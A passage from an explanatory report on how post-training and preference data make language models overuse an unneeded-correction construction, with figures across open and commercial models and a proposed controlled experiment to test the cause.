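The construction was also more common in the preferred answers in public preference datasets, by 14.7% in the data for Tülu 3 and 26.5% in the data for OLMo 2. It became more frequent after supervised fine-tuning in all five open model families that the researchers tested, and rose again after DPO in the two families with a DPO version.

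These results support post-training as a cause, but they don't reproduce the commercial models' overuse of the construction. Ten of the 12 open versions used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 for people and 2.4 to 8.7 for the commercial models. Something in the commercial models' training must have raised the rate much further, but the study can't identify what.

A developer could add preference pairs in which the only difference is that one version contains an unneeded correction, and mark the version without it as better. Boggia suggests pruning promotional examples from the fine-tuning data as well. Such changes take effect only in the next training run and affect every user. A reward that penalises the wording would also discourage useful corrections. Intervening in pre-training can have even worse side effects. Mahapatra's strongest setting for spreading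 a small model's probabilities more evenly raised its perplexity from 48 to 787.

Changing the preference data, however, could test the cause directly. Peng and colleagues propose starting several training runs from the same fine-tuned model, with the same prompts and number of updates. Some runs would use the original preference data, and others would use a copy in which only the pairs containing the construction were edited. If use of the construction grew with the original data but not with the edited data, the original pairs would be responsible. If it grew equally with both, researchers would have to look elsewhere in the training.
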